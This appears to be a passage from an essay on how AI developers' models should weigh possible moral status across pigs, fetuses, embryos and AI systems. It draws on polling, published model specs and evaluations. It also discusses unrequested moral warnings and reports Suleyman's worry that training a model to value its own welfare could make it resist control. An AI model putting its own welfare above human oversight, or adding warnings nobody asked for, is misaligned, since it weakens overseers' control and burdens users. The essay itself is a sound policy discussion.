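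An instruction to give weight to any being that might matter would cover pigs, fish and crabs, but also fetuses, frozen embryos, brain organoids and perhaps the AI system itself. Pig farmers, fertility clinics and supporters of abortion rights would all dislike some of the results. Anima International suggests that advocates could promote the general value without emphasising animals, because emphasising them might provoke opposition. But the general value will also provoke opposition once people notice that a fetus may be able to suffer in the second trimester.

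### Animals, abortion and party

Polling only partly supports Weatherson's remark that vegetarians and opponents of abortion are in opposite political camps in America. In May 2026, Gallup asked Americans whether 20 behaviours were morally acceptable. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that 49 per cent considered abortion acceptable and 41 per cent thought it wrong. Fifty-nine per cent accepted medical research on stem cells from human embryos, and 57 per cent accepted buying clothes made of fur. Americans were almost evenly split on medical testing on animals.

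Democrats and Republicans differed by 55 percentage points on abortion and by much less on animals. Good Faith Media's *Gallup Poll Finds Increasingly Restrictive Beliefs on Morality of Several Issues* gives the Democrats' figure for abortion, and subtracting the gap puts the Republicans' at about 18 per cent. The figures for fur and animal testing come from Newsweek (2026), and those for cloning come from Catholic World Report's *Gallup poll* (2026).

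| Morally acceptable | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 73% | about 18% |
| Wearing animal fur | 47% | 70% |
| Medical testing on animals | 43% | 51% |
| Cloning animals | 27% | 25% |

Party totals don't show how individuals combine these answers, but they set a minimum for how many people hold each combination. About 82 per cent of Republicans did not call abortion acceptable, and 49 per cent did not call animal testing acceptable. Those figures add up to 131 per cent, so at least 31 per cent of Republicans accepted neither. Among Democrats, 73 per cent accepted abortion and 57 per cent did not accept animal testing, so at least 30 per cent held both views.

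These answers are only indirect evidence about caution. Someone may object to animal testing because they are certain it is wrong, not because they are in doubt, and none of Gallup's 20 questions was about eating meat. But given these numbers, a developer can't treat concern for animals as a left-wing cause, or assume that people who have it will welcome the same concern for fetuses.

Some people accept both conclusions as part of a single outlook. In 1983, Cardinal Joseph Bernardin of Chicago began promoting a "consistent ethic of life", which combined opposition to abortion, nuclear war and capital punishment. Bernardin was concerned with human life, but the Catholic theologian Charles Camosy, who also opposes abortion, argued in *For Love of Animals* (2013) that Christians should refuse meat from factory farms.

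### What two developers have written

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution, a long statement of the values it wants its Claude models to have. It includes the welfare of animals and of all sentient beings in a list of things Claude should weigh. In *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor now on Anthropic's staff, counts at least fourteen values in that list, which is in no order of priority. On contested political and social questions, of which abortion is a clear example, Anthropic instead prescribes "professional reticence", meaning that Claude should present balanced perspectives and not argue for one.

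Anthropic asks Claude to weigh the interests of animals but, by default, to avoid taking a side on abortion. Informed people disagree about abortion, but they also disagree about killing animals for food, as Matheson stressed, so disagreement doesn't justify treating the two subjects differently. A better reason is that the value on Anthropic's list is welfare, while the dispute over abortion is mostly about killing. Hardly anyone defends making a hen suffer for no reason, so Claude can count her suffering without deciding whether it would be wrong to kill her painlessly.

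That reason justifies mentioning better conditions for hens, but it would not justify urging people to stop eating animals while staying neutral on abortion. Anthropic would have to justify that difference by the burden of pregnancy or by sentience, which distinguishes pigs from early fetuses but less clearly from later ones.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, treats the two subjects more alike. In its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells them to answer moral questions by presenting laws, social norms and cultural perspectives "without taking a stance". Its example is whether euthanasia should be legal. OpenAI says that forming opinions is a core part of human autonomy, and that an assistant's goal is to assist humanity, not shape it. The changes OpenAI has since listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) are about other matters, such as conversations with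 teenagers.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks whether it is better to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder. OpenAI approves of a reply that sets out the advantages of each, including that adoption can save a life. It disapproves of a reply that recommends adoption on ethical and environmental grounds, because the "overly moralistic tone" might alienate people with valid reasons for choosing a breeder. A model that followed this example would presumably also avoid lecturing users about eating pork.

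OpenAI makes an exception to neutrality for fundamental violations of human rights, such as genocide and slavery, which its models should clearly call wrong. The exception is sensible, but it is hard to apply to abortion. Opponents think abortion violates the fetus's right to life, and supporters think a ban violates the woman's rights over her body. A model can remain neutral only if OpenAI has decided that neither claim is clear enough to trigger the exception. The exception covers only human rights, so it excludes even severe mistreatment of animals.

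The exception also works best for wrongs that most people already recognise, so it has the same weakness as Baker's test for reasonable views. A company in a society that accepted slavery might have told its assistant to take no stance on it either.

### How models answer

In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) tested how 17 language models judge 1,003 short speciesist statements, such as a remark by someone who loves a new pigskin jacket. The study defined speciesism as discrimination based on species membership. The models had to label each statement as speciesist or not, and as morally wrong or acceptable.

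On average, the models labelled 86 per cent of the statements speciesist but only 34 per cent morally wrong. They labelled the use of animals for fur wrong in 49 per cent of cases and for meat in 28 per cent. They labelled statements about rabbits wrong most often (69 per cent) and statements about sheep least often (27 per cent). Newer models were no stricter. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet labelled 30, 19 and 21 per cent of the statements wrong.

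In a separate test with longer answers, the models often rationalised harm to farmed animals but refused to do so for other animals. In rescue dilemmas, they chose one human over several animals more often than people did. But they tended to favour an animal over a human if the researchers described the animal as more capable.

Jotautaitė and colleagues conclude that the models reproduce entrenched cultural norms, and the difference between fur and meat supports that conclusion. But the models could choose only "wrong" or "acceptable", so a model built to treat the question as contested had no suitable answer, which may partly explain the low figure for meat. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

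Anima International describes a more recent project that looked at practical requests. Most models called animal welfare important when asked about it directly. They differed more in how often they raised effects on animals that the request didn't mention, and most of all in whether they defended animals when a user objected. A value that a developer writes down may therefore affect how a model discusses ethics but not how it writes a shopping list.

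For abortion, the nearest comparison is a test of political balance in which Anthropic scored models on how well they engage with opposing perspectives and how often they refuse to answer. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, Grok 4 scored 96, two Claude models scored 95, GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 scored 66. Anthropic was grading its own products, though it ranked two competitors above them. The scores cover politics in general, so a model could do well overall and still be one-sided about abortion.

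A model could also score high for balance and still call a remark about bacon acceptable without hesitation, since most people don't think of bacon as a political subject. Whether a model gives both sides of a question depends on whether someone has already noticed that people disagree about it.

A model may not follow its written instructions. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers against the developers' own published rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, averaging 84 per cent on an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution. GPT-4.1 averaged 79 per cent on OpenAI's rules and did worse on avoiding political manipulation, although OpenAI's models were better at presenting varied political opinions.

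### One rule and three requests

Suppose a developer writes a rule that if a request involves killing a being that might have moral status, the AI system should mention that possibility and suggest an alternative. One user asks for a pork recipe. Another is seven weeks pregnant and asks how to get an abortion. A laboratory asks for help with a protocol for taking stem cells from five-day embryos.

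Read literally, the rule produces three warnings. The cook learns that the pig might matter and that mushrooms would also work. The woman learns that the fetus might matter and that she could consider adoption. The laboratory gets the same remark about its embryos and a suggestion to use models grown from stem cells. More precise versions of the rule give different results:

| When the rule calls for a warning | Pork recipe | Abortion at seven weeks | Embryo protocol |
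|---|---|---|---|
| The being might have moral status | Warning | Warning | Warning |
| The being might be sentient | Warning | No warning | No warning |
| The being might have moral status and refraining is easy | Warning | Usually no warning | Depends on the research |
| Experts dispute the being's status | Warning | Warning | Warning |
| The public argues about the being's status | Probably no warning | Warning | Warning |

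The sentience version matches what many people who avoid meat already believe. The answer would be different for a woman 18 weeks pregnant, because Birch counts her fetus as a sentience candidate. Even then, his framework would support telling her about fetal pain but not advising her against the abortion.

The version about burden is hard to apply because an assistant seldom knows whether a woman is in Guerrero's easy circumstances or has no money and a dangerous heart condition, and asking would be intrusive. The assistant would have to assume that the burden is usually heavy, which the studies of women who were refused abortions support. It can more safely assume that someone asking for a recipe has other things to eat.

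The last two versions show that telling a model to consider disagreement is ambiguous. Matheson treats disagreement among experts as a reason for caution, so it triggers a warning. Anthropic and OpenAI treat disagreement as a reason to hold back, which would remove every warning in those two rows. A developer who writes only that a model should "take care with contested questions" has not specified which response they want.

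Warnings also affect people who ignore them, and the invented numbers from earlier can show how much this matters. Suppose that one warning in 200 changes what a user does. Let *d* be the annoyance or distress that each warning causes. A warning is then worthwhile when *pW*/200 > *C*/200 + *d*, or

*p* > (*C* + 200*d*)/*W*.

For the recipe, let *C* be 1, *W* be 1,000 and *d* be 0.01. The threshold is 3/1,000, or 0.3 per cent. For the pregnancy, let *C* be 2,000, *W* be 10,000 and *d* be 20, because an unwanted moral warning may distress a woman who is already under strain. The threshold is 6,000/10,000, or 60 per cent, three times the threshold for a woman deciding only for herself. If killing the fetus is 1,000 times as bad as the burden, *W* is 2,000,000 and the threshold falls to 0.3 per cent, the same as for the recipe.

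A developer is in some ways like the legislator who makes other people bear the burden of her caution, although a user can ignore an assistant more easily than a law. The calculation also leaves out whether a warning would tell the user anything new. A cook preparing pork knows that a pig died for it, and a woman seeking an abortion has almost certainly heard that some people think it wrong, so neither learns much from being told that the pig or the fetus might matter morally. But a cook who asks how to boil a live crab may not know that crabs might feel pain or that they can be stunned first.

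### The dispute over AI welfare

On 8 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models (Shanklin, *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior' toward its AI*, 2026). The ban took effect on 12 November. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026) reported that the ban applies only in extreme cases and leaves people free to vent ordinary frustration, write dark fiction or do research.

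IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) described a backlash from people who worried about users' control and about treating software like a person. But the ban doesn't require anyone to think Claude is a person. AFP's *Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour against its Claude AI* (2026) noted that the policy does not explicitly cite "model welfare". Someone could support it purely for the sake of other people, as Kant opposed cruelty to animals.

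Anthropic takes seriously the possibility that Claude has moral status. In passages of the constitution that Fortune (2026) quoted, it writes that it does not want to overstate the likelihood that Claude matters morally or "dismiss it out of hand", and that it is uncertain what Claude's well-being would consist of. This uncertainty makes caution harder than it is with crabs. Birch's test for a sentience candidate requires evidence about what might harm the being, and nobody has shown that insults harm Claude.

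Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has made two objections. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*, reported his statement in September that "AIs are not conscious" and his warning that Claude's training could make AI impossible to control. Dastin (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief calls out Anthropic’s approach to AI consciousness*, added that Suleyman shares Anthropic's concern for managing AI safely. In a podcast interview that TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) covered in December, he called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", arguing that a model that learns in training that its own welfare matters will be very hard to control. Microsoft would not adopt comparable measures, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026).

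The objection about control would matter even if Suleyman were wrong about consciousness. It is a version of the reply that abstaining is not morally safe, because caution toward one being might endanger everyone else. Suppose that neglecting a model's welfare would be a wrong of 1,000 points if the model has moral status, and that training it to care about its welfare has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster of 1,000,000 points. The expected harm from the training is then 10,000 points, so even certainty that the model has moral status would not justify it. If the chance of disaster were one in a million, the expected harm would be 1 point, and a credence of just over 0.1 per cent would justify the training.

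This is a reason to judge each measure separately. A ban on extreme cruelty takes almost nothing from users and does not by itself teach a model to protect its own interests. Suleyman's objection applies much more strongly to the training than to the ban. Anthropic can reply that, as Rozenshtein explains, the constitution absolutely forbids Claude only seven things, and undermining human oversight is one of them. Whether a model would keep to that prohibition while valuing its own welfare is a factual question, and *SpecEval*'s results are a reason not to assume that it would.

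The sides in this dispute don't match those in the abortion debate. Suleyman and Anthropic are competitors who both say they want AI to be safe. In an encyclical of May 2026, Pope Leo XIV wrote that machines "do not feel joy or pain", although his Church urges caution about embryos that feel neither. A sentientist might worry about a future AI system but not a five-day embryo.

### Uniform caution, a stated criterion, or the user's choice

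A developer could apply caution uniformly, to pigs, fetuses, embryos and anything else that might matter. Nobody could accuse it of protecting only the beings its staff or customers like, and some opponents of abortion and some animal advocates would see part of their concern taken seriously. The best objection is that the caution principle is itself disputed. If Weatherson and Harman are right, the developer would be pressing a mistaken philosophical principle on people who had reached sound conclusions. Uniform caution also needs a criterion in practice, because it has to exclude things like trees and bricks.

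A developer could instead choose a criterion and publish it. For example, it might state that its models give weight to any being with a realistic possibility of sentience, and explain how it judges what is realistic. Users could then predict the models' behaviour, and critics could test it and point out inconsistencies, as Abbate did with Francione. Anthropic considers specific rules like this more predictable and testable than broad principles, but easier to apply badly in situations nobody foresaw.

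The drawback is that any useful criterion favours one side of the abortion debate. Many opponents of abortion will reject sentience as a criterion because it excludes early fetuses, and sentientism is itself uncertain. A criterion that included every living human being would offend as many people on the other side. Training may also fail to give the model the company's doubts about its own criterion. Anima International would like to give models precise degrees of confidence, such as 98 per cent that they should treat animals as sentient and 70 per cent that they should work to abolish slaughter for food, but it thinks current methods are closer to either teaching a value or not teaching it.

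The remaining option is to inform users and leave contested cases to them. This respects that the woman, not the assistant, has to live with her decision. It also limits the damage if a company is wrong about moral status, because its mistake doesn't become the default opinion of millions of people. This option is the closest to OpenAI's approach, and to Anthropic's approach on political questions.

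An assistant that stays silent about a moral dispute still favours one side. If it gives a pork recipe without comment, it helps the cook and the farmer, and the pig cannot object. An opponent of abortion will say the same about the fetus when an assistant lists clinics without comment. If the assistant adds a warning, it favours the other side, so no reply is neutral between them. OpenAI recognises part of this problem when it writes that refusing to discuss a polarizing topic "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". Its remedy is to discuss any topic a user raises, but this does not help a being whose interests no user thinks to ask about.

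Leaving the choice to users also doesn't work when nobody is there to choose. AI agents increasingly carry out tasks such as ordering food for an office, and an agent that always buys the cheapest eggs in effect gives the hens' suffering no weight. Anima International proposes that such an agent buy higher-welfare products if the extra cost is reasonable. The company that owns the agent could overrule this default, but most companies probably won't think about it, so the developer can't avoid making a choice.

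For conversations, leaving the decision to the user is the best of the three if the assistant answers fully and fairly when someone asks whether a pig or a fetus matters. It should explain the Deprivation Argument to a woman who wants to hear the case against abortion as carefully as it explains the evidence on pigs to a cook who asks about them. It can also offer facts that a person probably lacks and could easily use, such as how to stun a crab. Developers of agents that act alone need a criterion, and a realistic possibility of suffering is the easiest to defend, because an agent can often reduce suffering cheaply without settling whether killing is wrong. A purchasing agent will choose eggs far more often than it will face any question about a fetus, but the developer should still publish the criterion so that people who object that it leaves out embryos can argue against it.
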